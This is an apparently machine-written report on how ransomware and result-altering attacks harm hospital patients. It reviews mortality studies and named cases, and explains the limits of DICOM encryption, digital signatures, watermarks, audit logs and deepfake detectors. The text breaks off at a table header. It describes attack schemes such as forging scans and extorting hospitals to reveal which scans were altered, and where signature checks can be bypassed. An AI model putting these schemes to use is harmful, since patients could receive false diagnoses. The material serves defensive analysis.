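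The number of patients fell by 17–24% in the first week of a ransomware attack and recovered within three weeks. In-hospital deaths among patients already admitted when the attack began rose by 34–38%. These figures come from the published abstract, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay's earlier working paper, *Hacked to Pieces?*, gave somewhat different results, which news reports from 2023 use.

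| Result | Published version | Working paper |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in patient volume, first week | 17–24% | 17–25% |
| Rise in deaths, against same-state hospitals | 34% (13 per 1,000) | 21% (8 per 1,000) |
| Rise in deaths, against hospitals attacked later | 38% (14 per 1,000) | 36% (12 per 1,000) |

The 21% rise in the working paper could have been due to chance (P = 0.07). For the published version, the researchers compared each attacked hospital with matched, similar hospitals instead of every eligible hospital in the state, which may explain why that estimate grew.

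The average death rate in the published study was about 37 per 1,000 patients, and the estimated 34% rise takes it to about 50. The standard error implies a range of about 4 to 21 extra deaths per 1,000. Leaving out the two largest attacks, which each hit many hospitals, lowers the estimate only slightly.

The percentage probably exaggerates the rise for patients who were still in hospital on the day of an attack. It is based on the average of 37 deaths per 1,000 for everyone in the comparison, but these patients were sicker, and nearer 60 per 1,000 would have died anyway. For them, 13 extra deaths per 1,000 would be a rise of about a fifth. The number of extra deaths per 1,000 is safer to quote because it doesn't depend on the starting rate.

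A more serious doubt is that McGlave and colleagues found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days, a count that includes deaths after patients left the hospital. Attacks may have delayed discharges, so that some dying patients died in hospital instead of at home or in a hospice. But the 30-day estimate was too imprecise to rule out a rise of up to 12 deaths per 1,000.

Attacks did much more harm when they forced hospitals to divert ambulances or delay planned care. In the working paper, these 31 attacks led to 13–19 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. Across all attacks, deaths among Black patients rose by about 22 per 1,000. McGlave and colleagues connect this increase to other evidence that underserved patients suffer most when a hospital is under strain.

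The working paper also reports that ambulance arrivals at attacked hospitals fell by 26% in the first week. Medicare revenue from outpatient imaging fell by 44%, the largest drop of any outpatient service, which fits the Irish and English accounts of working scanners whose images nobody could open. Some of the fall in claims may reflect care that hospitals provided but, without computers, failed to bill for. However, the total number of emergency visits in each region barely changed, so most of the missing patients evidently went to other hospitals.

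Neprash and colleagues estimate that the attacks killed 69–76 Medicare patients, or about one a month over six years, according to Straw and colleagues. At 13 or 14 such deaths per 1,000 patients, this implies that only about 5,400 of the patients in the study were in a hospital when an attack began. The true total is probably higher, because the data leave out younger people with private insurance and anyone in a privately run Medicare plan. The estimate also omits patients who arrived after an attack started. The working paper found 4–5 extra deaths per 1,000 among those admitted in the first week, but hospitals turn some patients away during an attack, so the ones they admit may be sicker than usual.

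### When patients go to the hospital next door

On 1 May 2021, ransomware hit Scripps Health, a group whose four hospitals handled about a quarter of hospital stays in the San Diego area. The disruption lasted four weeks. Two nearby University of California hospitals had working computers, but they had to treat many of the patients Scripps couldn't.

*Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) compared the two hospitals' emergency departments in the four-week periods before, during and after the attack. *Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes* (Pham, Loo and colleagues, 2024) studied cardiac arrests at the same hospitals over the same 12 weeks.

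| At the two neighbouring hospitals | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department visits | 6,114 | 7,039 | 6,704 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Patients who left without being seen | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Median wait for a treatment space | 21 minutes | 31 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |
| Cardiac arrests outside hospital | 10 | 22 | 12 |
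| Of these, survived with good neurological outcome | 4 (40%) | 1 (4.5%) | 5 (42%) |

Dameff and colleagues label the ambulance and walk-out figures as means, but they are almost certainly four-week totals, because the two departments together saw only about 218 patients a day before the attack.

Visits were also higher after the attack than before it, so the season or the pandemic may account for some of the increase. Visits during the attack were about 10% above the average of the periods before and after, rather than the 15% the paper reports. The rise in ambulance arrivals is harder to attribute to the season or the pandemic, because it was larger and mostly disappeared when Scripps recovered.

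The neighbouring hospitals coped well with strokes. They diagnosed more than twice as many as before, yet the median time from arrival to a CT scan was 18 minutes, compared with 19 before the attack. But for patients who needed a bed, the median stay in the emergency department rose from about ten hours to almost 14.

The most alarming result in either study is that survival in good neurological condition after cardiac arrest fell from 40% to 4.5%, but the lower figure is based on only 22 patients. At the earlier rate, about nine of them would have survived in good condition, and only one did. One more would have doubled the rate to 9%.

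Cardiac arrests do not seem to have become more common in San Diego County. Ambulance crews recorded 258 during the attack and 225 before it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Crews were probably taking more of these patients to the two hospitals because Scripps was diverting ambulances. Pham and colleagues suggest that longer journeys may have delayed treatment, or that staff in the crowded hospitals may have had less time for each patient. They lacked complete data on journey times and on whether a bystander had attempted resuscitation.

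The patients may also have had a worse outlook from the start. Before the attack, 33% of all the cardiac arrests in the study, inside and outside hospital, began with a heart rhythm treatable with an electric shock, compared with 21% during the attack and 47% afterwards. These differences could also be chance, but people with such rhythms are generally much more likely to survive, so the lower share during the attack might account for part of the fall in survival.

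### Why the Medicare study found no extra deaths nearby

McGlave and colleagues found that neighbouring hospitals took in most of an attacked hospital's patients, and found no evidence that deaths rose among the neighbouring hospitals' own patients. The published appendix reports the same results. A severe but small-scale effect in San Diego could easily go undetected in the Medicare data, which may explain the apparent conflict with the cardiac arrest study.

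If survival had stayed at 40%, about nine of the 22 cardiac arrest patients would have left hospital alive. Four did, so there were roughly five extra deaths. The two emergency departments admitted 1,722 patients in those four weeks, so that is about 3 extra deaths per 1,000 patients admitted. For the hospitals nearest to an attacked one, Neprash and colleagues estimate a change of 0.3 deaths per 1,000, with a range from about 9 fewer to 9 more. An increase as large as San Diego's is well within that range.

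Deaths are also only part of the harm. Three of the four people who survived a cardiac arrest outside hospital during the attack were discharged with poor neurological function, which a study that counted only deaths would not record.

The San Diego attack was also unusually severe. It disabled a large share of the region's hospital capacity for a month, whereas the Medicare study averages over many attacks that caused little disruption. The two hospitals were less than a mile from a Scripps hospital, so they were likely to receive more diverted patients than most neighbours.

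Evidence from California also supports the pattern of patients moving to nearby hospitals. Abouk and Powell studied attacks there from 2014 to 2020 in *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals* (2024). They found that emergency visits fell for a time at the attacked hospitals and rose at unattacked ones nearby.

Rural patients have fewer alternatives when their hospital is attacked. *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack?* (2024), which used the same database of attacks as the Medicare study, found severe disruption at rural hospitals. Straw and colleagues quote its finding that the nearest unattacked hospital was four to seven times further from an attacked rural hospital than from an attacked urban one. For someone having a heart attack, that distance may matter more than how crowded the other hospital is.

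### Which patients are most at risk?

The review that Straw and colleagues published in September 2026 covers many kinds of harm besides death. They collected 316 harms to patients, 132 from 59 published studies and 184 from Reddit posts. Clinicians on the team checked that each post was relevant.

The 316 entries include disruptions that the researchers judged to be a safety risk as well as actual injuries, and one entry may describe a problem that affected hundreds of people, so the total is not a count of injured patients. More than half of the entries are social media accounts, which are hard to verify. The review shows what can go wrong, but the researchers say it can't show how often each harm occurs.

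Two groups of patients seem to be at particular risk from hospital ransomware attacks. The first is people who need treatment within minutes or hours, such as those with a stroke, cardiac arrest or major injury. The second is people who rely on digital systems to stay well and can deteriorate quickly without them. A person with diabetes might lose access to data from a glucose sensor at home, become dangerously ill, and then arrive at a hospital that can't process blood tests normally. Cancer patients are also at risk because radiotherapy and chemotherapy depend heavily on computers. At one cancer centre, visits for infusions such as chemotherapy initially fell by 63% after an attack.

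Some of the harm appears slowly. In one study the review cites, the share of hip fracture patients who developed pressure ulcers rose from 2.1% before an attack to 3.1% afterwards. A Reddit user wrote that a relative's follow-up scan was cancelled because of an attack, that the relative's lung cancer returned unnoticed, and that the relative died soon afterwards.

Not every study has found harm. Zhao and colleagues, whom the review also cites, found no difference in deaths or length of stay between years with and without an attack, though a yearly average could easily obscure a few weeks of worse outcomes. Research on WannaCry is divided. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found no rise in emergency department deaths during the week of the attack. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*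 (Zhang, Ashrafian and colleagues, 2023) found higher mortality at the affected trusts over the whole year, which a week's disruption seems unlikely to explain by itself.

Straw and colleagues describe patients who suffered because information was missing or late. None of the harms in their article came from data that an attacker had deliberately altered. The closest examples are errors that arose as a side effect, which show that ransomware can damage the integrity of clinical data even when the attackers only wanted to lock it. Laboratory staff working without their usual systems put more incorrect names and case numbers on specimens, and some clinicians had to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory. A Reddit user alleged that a baby died after a monitor tracked the mother's heart rate and staff mistook it for the baby's. The user blamed problems with the monitors during an attack and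 didn't suggest tampering.

### Can anyone blame a single death on an attack?

The Medicare study can support the claim that attacks cause deaths without identifying anyone who died because of one. Suppose that 1,000 patients are in hospital when attacks begin and 50 die, when 37 would have died without the attacks. The attacks caused 13 deaths, but the figures don't show which 13. Without other evidence, the chance that any particular death was one of them is 13 in 50, or about a quarter. A civil court usually asks whether something was more likely than not to have caused a death, so a family that sued would need evidence about the patient's own care.

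Prosecutors in Germany faced this problem after ransomware hit University Hospital Düsseldorf in September 2020. The hospital had stopped accepting emergency patients, so an ambulance took a 78-year-old woman to Wuppertal, about 30 kilometres away. Her treatment started roughly an hour late, and she died. Prosecutors in Cologne investigated the unknown attackers for negligent homicide. Two months later they concluded they could not show that the delay had caused her death, because she was so ill that she would probably have died anyway.

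Straw and colleagues cite news reports that attribute the woman's death to the delay, but the prosecutors did not go that far. The case is poor evidence for the common claim that hers was the first death caused by ransomware, although the prosecutors' conclusion doesn't prove that the hour's delay made no difference.

The evidence in the Alabama case is more specific. In July 2019 a woman gave birth at Springhill Medical Center in Mobile while the hospital was dealing with a ransomware attack. The umbilical cord was around the baby's neck, and the baby suffered severe brain damage and died nine months later. The mother alleged in her lawsuit that the attack had disabled the baby's heart rate display at the nurses' station, so fewer people could notice the warning signs. In text messages cited in the case, the obstetrician wrote that she would have delivered by caesarean section if she had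 seen the readings.

The hospital denied responsibility, and the parties settled out of court for an undisclosed sum, according to SecureWorld (2024). The settlement does not establish the cause, since a hospital may pay to avoid a trial even if it was not at fault. But the lawsuit set out a clear sequence from the missing display to the decision that nobody made, and the Düsseldorf investigation never established such a sequence. The link is also plausible because the bedside monitor was apparently still recording the baby's heart rate, but the attack kept the readings from people who might have recognised the danger.

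The death after the Synnovis attack falls between the two, as the hospital named the delayed blood test as one of several contributing factors.

### How many disruptions go unreported?

In November 2026 the Health Management Academy, a US network for health system executives, counted 65 occasions since 2022 when a cyberattack disrupted hospital care. The Academy relied on news reports and public announcements, according to Van Alstin's *Cyberattacks on hospitals have disrupted patient care 65 times since 2022*. The Academy found that some incidents that delay surgery or divert ambulances are never reported to the federal government.

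The figure of 65 is best treated as a minimum, because a small hospital that cancels a day's operations may never appear in the news. The FBI counted 460 ransomware attacks on US healthcare in 2025 alone, but that count covers the whole sector, including clinics and suppliers, and many of those attacks may not have affected treatment.

Federal records are not designed to fill this gap, because they track breaches of patients' private information. US healthcare organisations must report these breaches, and the government publishes the reports. The American Hospital Association (2026) counts over 3,200 hacking incidents since 2020, affecting 574 million individuals. That is more than the US population, so many people must have been counted more than once. Researchers can learn from these reports whose data criminals may have seen, but a hospital can lose its scanners for a week without the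 reports recording it.

Harm to individual patients is even easier to miss. Staff normally report injuries and near misses through a computer system, which an attack may disable. Dameff and colleagues add that hospitals worry about legal liability. On Reddit, some staff wrote that they had feared losing their jobs if they reported problems related to an attack.

Medicare claims avoid some of these difficulties, because hospitals submit them to get paid and the claims record whether a patient died. In 2023 Neprash told Tradeoffs that one of her priorities was to extend the analysis beyond 2021. The published study still ends in 2021, so its estimate of deaths doesn't cover any of the 65 disruptions that the Academy counted.

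## How do attacks that alter results differ from ransomware?

Ransomware attacks have harmed patients mainly by delaying information or making it unavailable. In an attack that alters results, staff would still have the information, but some of it would be false.

| | Ransomware | Result-altering attack |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Payment from the hospital | Fraud, sabotage or harm to one person; possibly payment |
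| Visibility | Systems stop working and a demand appears | Systems seem to work normally |
| Patients reached | Often everyone who needs the locked systems | Anything from one patient to everyone whose data pass through the same point |
| Time to discovery | Usually hours after the systems lock | Possibly months or years |
| Fallback | Downtime procedures | None until someone becomes suspicious |
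| Recovery | Restore the systems and catch up on delayed work | Also find out which past results were false |

### Why a false result doesn't start a fallback

Ransomware is hard to miss, even for people outside the hospital. *Something to Talk About* (2026) matched 309 Facebook posts and 1,319 Reddit posts to 212 attacks on hospitals between 2018 and 2024. Intruders may be in the network for weeks beforehand, as they were in Ireland, but the attack is obvious once they lock the systems.

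Staff then turn to downtime procedures, the rehearsed ways of giving care, often on paper, when computer systems are unavailable. Staff working on paper at least know which information they lack. KFF Health News' *What One Hospital's Slow Recovery From a Cyberattack Means for Patients* reports that Johnson Memorial, a hospital in Indiana, updated its records with pen and paper for a month after an attack in October 2021.

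A false result gives them no such signal. *IoMT-SecAlarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting attacks on medical sensors, explains why with a simple model:

reading = f(patient's state, sensor noise)

An attack that alters results changes the reading but not the patient's state. A nurse at a central monitoring station sees only the reading, so a false heart rate of 150 looks the same as a real one. A second sensor on the same patient might show a different value, but sensor readings also differ for harmless reasons, such as different delays. A falsely normal reading is even harder to notice because it gives nobody a reason to check the patient at the bedside.

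Even a well-founded suspicion might not lead a hospital to switch to its backup procedures. Suppose a radiology department reads 200 scans a day and someone suspects that malware is altering one of them each day. Taking the archive offline would protect one patient a day but delay the results of the other 199. A manager might reasonably want better evidence first, and the malware could keep altering scans in the meantime.

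### A ten-day outage and a 90-day alteration

If ransomware closes the same department for ten days, it delays 2,000 scans (10 days × 200 scans a day). The wait may badly harm some patients. But the hospital can identify them from its bookings and referrals, scan the most urgent patients first or send them elsewhere, and gradually clear the backlog.

Now suppose instead that malware alters one scan in 200 for 90 days before anyone notices. The department has read 90 × 200, or 18,000, scans in that time, and the malware has changed 90 of them. This is far fewer than the 2,000 scans that the outage delayed, but the hospital doesn't know which 90 are false, so all 18,000 are in doubt:

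scans in doubt = scans per day × days on which tampering was possible

The number of altered scans isn't in the formula. A single altered scan would leave as many in doubt as 90 would.

The hospital can reduce the number of scans in doubt if it finds out when the malware arrived or which systems it was on. Mirsky and colleagues distinguish points where an attacker could reach every scan, such as the archive, from points where an attacker could reach only some, such as a radiologist's workstation. If the malware was only on a workstation that handled a tenth of the scans, 1,800 would be in doubt.

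Rereading all 18,000 scans at six minutes each, the pace of the radiologists in the CT-GAN experiment, would take 1,800 hours, or about a year's work for one full-time radiologist. The review might still miss the forgeries, since those radiologists misdiagnosed most altered scans even after a warning. If the reviewers also wrongly suspected 1% of the 17,910 genuine scans, they would raise about 179 false alarms, roughly twice the number of altered scans (90).

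The outage could still do more harm overall. Some of the 2,000 delayed patients might have a stroke or internal bleeding, while other tests might soon contradict many of the 90 false scans.

### Why a backup doesn't settle what was true

After ransomware, a hospital can end the outage by restoring its records from a clean backup and adding what staff wrote on paper, even if this takes months. After an attack that alters results, a backup from before the malware arrived would be clean but would contain none of the 18,000 scans made since. Later backups might contain the altered versions. Neither kind of backup would show which past results were true, and some patients might already have had an operation because of a false result.

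A software fault in Ireland best illustrates what such a review involves. HSE's *NIMIS ‘<’ Symbol Incident* (2018) describes how the national imaging system dropped the "less than" sign from some reports when it passed them to other programs. A report that a neck artery was "< 50%" narrowed could reach the surgeon as "50%", which might have led to an unnecessary operation. In 273 reports, the rest of the sentence disappeared as well.

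The fault affected 24,275 reports at 33 sites. That is about one report in 400, roughly half the rate in the example above. The errors dated back to 2011, but the HSE learned of them only when a radiologist reported the problem in July 2017. Staff installed a temporary fix within four days. The review of past reports took months, and the HSE published its final report in January 2018.

The reviewers found no harm to patients. They referred 63 reports for a closer look at the clinical effects, and found that one patient had missed a 12-month follow-up scan because of the fault. That patient's later scan showed nothing wrong. The HSE thought the other information doctors had about each patient had kept them from making serious mistakes.

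This is somewhat reassuring about rare errors in reports, but malware would probably be harder to deal with. The Irish fault followed a simple rule, so staff could search for every affected report. Most of these reports also had a correct version elsewhere in the system, so radiologists could compare the two. An attacker could choose the cases where a change mattered most, and might alter both copies.

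Someone deliberately altered a database from the Moscow laboratory that tested Russian athletes. They removed hundreds of presumptive positive findings, back-dated files and deleted the commands used to make the changes, according to the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA, 2019). WADA's account doesn't mention malware. Investigators could show the tampering because a whistleblower had given them a 2015 copy of the database. Even with that copy, the tampering threatened to hamper the cases of up to 145 of the 298 athletes with the most suspicious samples, Inside the Games reported. So a separate copy may prove that someone changed the data but still not restore everything that was lost.

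When two records disagree, a hospital may also suspect its staff before its computers. The Royal College of Physicians' *Computers make mistakes lose data and mangle things* describes a stroke unit where the computerised records from blood glucose meters didn't match the nurses' notes. Prosecutors accused two nurses of wilful neglect, and the court cleared them after three years of police work. Thimbleby's *Misunderstanding IT* describes what appears to be the same investigation, in which about 70 nurses faced disciplinary action and some went to prison, although the hospital's IT systems could not provide reliable evidence. The cause was corrupted data rather than a known attack, but malware that changed readings could put staff in the same position.

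### Do criminals have a reason to alter results?

Most cyberattacks are done for money, according to *A Survey on Offensive AI Within Cybersecurity* (2024), and ransomware already makes money from hospitals and universities. The University of California, San Francisco paid about $1.14 million for a tool to unlock data it needed for academic work, The Hospitalist reported. *Something to Talk About* cites an average recovery cost of $2.57 million per hospital in 2024, not counting any ransom, so paying can look cheaper.

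When ransomware closes a hospital's clinics, the pressure on the hospital grows every day. Filipek (2026), in *Healthcare Cyberattacks Are Changing*, calls downtime "the new pressure point". Secretly altered scans create no such pressure, because the hospital doesn't know it has a problem.

This is a good argument that ransomware gangs will mostly keep doing what they do now. It is much weaker for attackers who don't want money from the hospital, because someone who wants to change a particular patient's result gains nothing from locking the whole archive.

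### Fraud, harm to one person, and sabotage

Insurance fraud is one possible motive. Mirsky and colleagues give the example of someone who fakes a car accident and adds a small brain haemorrhage to their own scan, which an insurer would find very hard to refute. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) suggests that fraud using manipulated images could be harder to detect than fraud using false diagnostic codes. A patient might also alter a scan to get treatment ahead of others, according to the survey of offensive AI.

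People have already committed fraud with medical records, and they don't always need malware. *Practice nurse disqualified for hacking computers to forge prescriptions* (McDonald, 2020) describes a practice nurse in Australia who used two GPs' usernames and passwords to forge prescriptions. She also forged a letter, supposedly from a GP, about a relative's mental health. She already worked at the practice, so she could log in with the passwords.

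The closest medical precedent for an attack on one patient is a British case from the 1990s. *Your life in a hacker's hands* (Gosling, 1995) reports that a hospital employee gained unauthorised access to a patient's files and that someone altered the dosage details. The patient almost received a lethal overdose, but an alert nurse intervened. The article gives no motive and doesn't mention malware. The case shows that a false entry in a working system can nearly kill a patient, and that a nurse who recognises an abnormal dose can be the last safeguard.

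A patient may also face a threat from someone at home. *Abusing the Internet of Medical Things* (2026) considers abusers as possible attackers of connected devices, including in child abuse cases. An abuser who lives with the patient may already have access to the phone that receives the readings, and would not need to get into a hospital's network.

The strongest precedent for malware that alters results is sabotage outside medicine. Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges. SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) analyses an even older example, malware from 2005 that made small, systematic changes to the results of high-precision engineering and physics programs. The malware was also built to spread through a facility so that a second computer would give the same wrong answer, since checking the calculation on an uninfected computer would have exposed it.

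Nearly a decade before SentinelLABS published its analysis of fast16, someone uploaded part of the malware to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs. Only one of those programs flagged it, with limited confidence. This is good evidence that result-altering malware can go unnoticed for years. However, SentinelLABS doesn't name a victim or say which calculations went wrong. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, writes that fast16 was almost certainly state-sponsored, probably American, and deployed against Iran.

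A government with the skill to sabotage a nuclear programme could probably alter a scan. Mirsky and colleagues imagine a state adding cancer to a political candidate's scan so that the candidate withdraws. No such case is publicly known, and a candidate would probably get a second opinion, perhaps with a new scan at another hospital. The nuclear sabotage shows that governments will alter results for a sufficiently valuable target, but it is little help in judging the risk to ordinary patients.

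### Holding data integrity to ransom

Mirsky and colleagues also describe how an attacker could make money from altered results, by changing a few scans and then demanding payment to reveal which ones. The main objection to a profit motive would then no longer apply, because the hospital would know about the attack and have an urgent reason to pay. In the example above, if the attacker changed 90 scans, the hospital would not know which of the 18,000 to trust.

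The scheme's weakness is that the hospital couldn't verify that the list it bought was complete. Staff can test whether a tool unlocks their files. If the attacker supplies a list of 90 scans, staff can confirm that those 90 are false, but not that there are no others. A careful hospital would still have to check the other 17,910, so the list would mainly help it decide where to start.

Even in ordinary ransomware attacks, criminals don't always do what they promised after a hospital pays. Kansas Heart Hospital paid in 2016 and then received a second demand, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Kansas Heart Hospital Ransomware Attack*. A frightened hospital might still pay for a list of patients whose results were altered, since knowing about 90 of them is better than knowing about none.

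There seems to be no public case of this kind of extortion, although a hospital that paid might never disclose it. The nearest example is a 2018 ransomware attack on a Californian podiatry practice, which reported "unauthorized alteration and potential corruption" of its medical files, according to Baffle's *Ransomware Attacks* (2019). The example is weak because locking a file alters it, so the notice may describe only ordinary ransomware damage. The quoted notice also doesn't mention false results or a demand for money to identify them.

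### What carries over from ransomware

Hospitals can't rely on an outage to reveal altered results, or on a backup to correct them. But both kinds of attacker can use the same routes to get in. SC Media's *Hospital security compromised by social engineering and poor network practices* (2026) describes a security tester, Dahvid Schloss, who posed as a new employee and talked his way past a nurse into a restricted records room. He also found that MRI machines and other critical devices were often on the same network as the guest Wi-Fi. This is a vulnerability rather than an incident, but an intruder could use it to lock a scanner's computer or to interfere with its images.

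Segmentation, or dividing a network so that an intrusion in one part cannot easily reach the others, should limit both ransomware and attacks that alter results. In a simulation by Patel and colleagues, a more connected network had 56.3% more "cyber exposure", a measure that gives more weight to important systems, than a segmented one. The researchers made links between departments about four times as likely in the connected version and chose the other settings themselves, so the result supports segmentation in general but doesn't show how much it would help a real hospital.

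Network segmentation may do less against an attack on one patient than against ransomware. Ransomware usually does more damage, and earns more, the further it spreads. Someone who wants to change a single scan has good reason to stay on one machine, where they are less likely to be noticed. An employee with a valid password may not need to cross from one network segment to another.

Hospitals depend on suppliers in both cases too, but they can see when a supplier's system goes down, whereas they may need the supplier to tell them that results are wrong. The attack on Change Healthcare, which processes insurance claims in the United States, caused a long outage and may have exposed the data of about 192.7 million people despite a ransom payment, according to AJMC's *Emphasis on Cybersecurity in Medical Practices* (2026). A supplier can also delay the discovery of false results, as in the Irish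 imaging fault. The head of the HSE told staff that the supplier had known about the missing symbol for 18 months without informing the health service, according to The Irish Times' *Experts to advise HSE on how to review major software glitch*.

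## How can a hospital tell whether an image or reading has been altered?

Some checks can show whether a file has changed since a device produced it. Others look for signs of forgery in an image or compare a result with separate evidence about the patient. No single check covers every point where malware could change data, so a hospital needs to know what each one can rule out.

### What encryption can show

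Encrypting data sent between computers can reveal changes made along the way. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2022a* (2022), the security part of the imaging standard, requires the computers to drop the connection if an encrypted image fails the receiver's integrity check, so staff would see a failed transfer rather than the altered image.

A successful transfer shows only that the image arrived as the other computer sent it, not that it was accurate before it was sent or will stay unchanged in the archive. The receiving computer must also verify the sender's identity, or malware could pose as the scanner. Computers prove their identity with certificates, digital documents that an issuer vouches for. The current edition of the standard, NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2026c* (2026), assumes that each system has some way to check the certificates it receives. If a hospital hasn't set up these checks, its systems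 may make encrypted connections to the wrong computer.

### How a viewer checks a scanner's signature

A digital signature stays with the scan after the transfer, so it can reveal changes made in the archive. NEMA specifies how a device creates one, and LEADTOOLS's *Working with DICOM Digital Signatures*, a help page for software developers, explains how the receiver checks it. For a chest CT, the process would go as follows:

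1. The scanner puts selected parts of the file, such as the pixels and the patient's name, through a hash function. This calculation turns any amount of data into a short value, and changing even one pixel gives a different value.
2. The scanner encrypts the value with its private key, a secret number that no other device should have. The encrypted value is the signature.
3. The scanner adds the signature to the file, with a certificate that identifies the key's owner and contains a matching public key.
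4. When a radiologist opens the scan, the viewer checks that it can trust the certificate. It then uses the public key to recover the scanner's hash value.
5. The viewer calculates the hash value again from the file it received. If the two values match, the signed parts have almost certainly not changed since the scanner signed them.

Suppose malware in the archive adds a nodule to a scan that the scanner has digitally signed. The altered pixels give a different hash value from the one the scanner signed, so the viewer can warn the radiologist. The malware can't forge the scanner's signature without its private key. The warning wouldn't show the original image, so the hospital would still need another copy or a new scan.

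A valid signature doesn't prove that the scan is accurate. If malware on the scanner's own computer adds the nodule before step 1, the scanner signs the false image and every later check succeeds. A glucose sensor that signed its readings would have the same weakness. An infected sensor could sign a reading of 270 when the patient's glucose was 120, and the signature would still pass the dosing program's check.

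The signature also doesn't protect a scan if the viewer skips steps 4 and 5. Products that follow NEMA's basic rules for signatures need only check them "wherever possible", so some may not. Mirsky and colleagues advise administrators to confirm that radiologists' viewers verify signatures. A viewer should also warn the user when a scan that should have a signature arrives without one, because malware could otherwise avoid the check by deleting the signature.

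An archive may have a legitimate reason to remove the scanner's signature. For example, it might store a number in a different form, which changes the hash without changing the meaning. Under the rules, the archive must remove any signature that may have become invalid and sign the parts of the file it could verify on arrival. The viewer then depends on the archive's signature instead of the scanner's. This is reasonable if the archive is secure, but malware that controlled the archive might be able to sign a false scan with the archive's key.

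Hospitals also need to know which parts of the file a signature covers. The standard's basic method leaves this to other rules. If a signature covers the pixels but not the patient's name, someone could change the name on a genuine scan and the signature would still be valid. The standard also allows devices to use MD5, an old hash function that its inventor no longer recommends.

Much of this setup happens outside the radiology department. Service or installation engineers typically put the private key on the device, according to NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2024c* (2024), and each hospital needs its own policy for issuing certificates. A new scanner with a signature feature may therefore produce no working signatures until someone completes the setup.

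Laboratory results have less protection. *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (Brüggemann, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) explains that version 2 of HL7, the usual format for such results, has almost no security features of its own. A newer format, FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), comes with guidance on signatures and audit logs but doesn't require either. A hospital could still protect results with other software, but neither format guarantees that a result, such as a potassium level, will arrive with a signature.

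### Watermarks and audit logs

A watermark is a faint signal hidden in the image itself. Editing the image damages the signal, and software can look for the damage. Unlike an ordinary signature, a watermark may show which part of the image someone changed. But adding a watermark alters the pixels, and Mirsky and colleagues suggest that the added noise might interfere with diagnosis. A radiologist looking for a tiny nodule has good reason to object to even very small changes. If malware changes the image before the watermark is added, the watermark would protect the false version, as a signature would.

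An audit log might show that someone replaced an archived scan at 3 a.m. using the account of a technologist who was on holiday. That would be a strong reason to investigate, and it could narrow the period in which scans are in doubt. But a log can't show whether an image matches the patient, and a change made with a doctor's stolen password may look routine. Malware that edits the stored file directly might leave no entry, because it bypasses the archive program that writes the log. Sending a copy of each entry to a separate computer makes it harder for an intruder to erase the evidence.

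### How many hospitals use these checks?

The 2019 CT-GAN study by Mirsky and colleagues found little sign that anyone used digital signatures or watermarks to detect altered scans. Some suppliers offered signatures, but the researchers had never seen a PACS that used them, and they found no medical product with watermarks. A PACS supplier whose customers had left encryption off told them that some systems did not support it.

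Encryption still seemed rare in late 2025, at least among publicly reachable systems. Brüggemann and colleagues scanned the internet that October and found that only 410 of 9,141 DICOM services (under 5%) and two of 917 HL7 services supported encrypted connections. About a third of services using FHIR, which runs on ordinary web technology, supported them. Of the 410 DICOM services, 111 used outdated versions of the encryption protocol, and 95 used self-signed certificates, which do little to prove a service's identity to a computer that hasn't been set up to trust them.

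The scan by Yaben and colleagues in January 2026 had similar results. Only 42 of the 4,021 DICOM systems they counted refused a connection from a stranger. The October scan calls for caution because it didn't exclude decoys. Yaben and colleagues had to discard 39% of the systems they first found because these were decoys or other false results. Brüggemann and colleagues sent a questionnaire to the operators of the systems in their scan. Only 26 people replied, and 13 of them said their system was a decoy.

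Neither internet scan could cover well-protected hospitals, whose imaging machines and archives shouldn't be visible online, so the true rate of encryption in hospitals could be much higher than 5%. The scans also didn't test signatures, watermarks or logs. Brüggemann and colleagues say that healthcare facilities don't use DICOM's security features and that many products don't include them, but this is an expert judgement rather than a count.

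They also argue that a competent hospital might leave encryption off because certificates expire. An expired certificate can stop two medical devices from communicating, with unpredictable effects on patients. They think encryption inside a hospital may not be worth this risk. The argument is weaker for signatures, because viewing software could still open a scan whose certificate has expired and show a warning.

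### Can software recognise a forged scan?

A forensic detector checks an image for traces left by a generative model, such as unusually smooth texture or grain that doesn't match the surrounding tissue. It doesn't need a signature or an original copy, so a hospital could use it on scans already in the archive.

Investigators can look for edits in a photograph by checking for the faint noise pattern left by the camera's sensor, which an edited area may lack. Mirsky and colleagues found that this method didn't work on CT scans without further development, because the calculation that builds the scan image changes the noise. Newer detectors instead learn from large collections of real and fake medical images.

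Li, Xing and colleagues built MedForensics, a collection of images that are half real and half made by 12 generative models, for *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (2025). Their detector checks for odd textures and unusual relationships between neighbouring pixels, and compares each new image with a few labelled examples. Chen and colleagues trained a detector on MedForge, their collection of edited scans, together with 30,000 genuine images. This detector first marks the suspicious area, then produces an explanation and a verdict.

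*The K-Space Signature* (Raciti, Guarnera and colleagues, 2026) converts a brain MRI into frequencies, which separate broad shapes from fine detail, and then subtracts the average pattern of real brains. This removes much of the anatomy and leaves traces of the scanner or generative model that produced the image. *HexMIL* (Pontorno, Guarnera and colleagues, 2026) looks for small altered areas in chest CT scans. It scores patches of each slice, then combines the slices and gives more weight to the suspicious ones.

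Pontorno and colleagues report their main results as AUC, the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen altered scan a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing would give 50%. AUC differs from accuracy, the share of images a detector labels correctly, so the last row of the table can't be compared directly with the others.

| Detector | Data | Type of fake | Generators seen in training | Generators not seen in training |
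|---|---|---|---|---|
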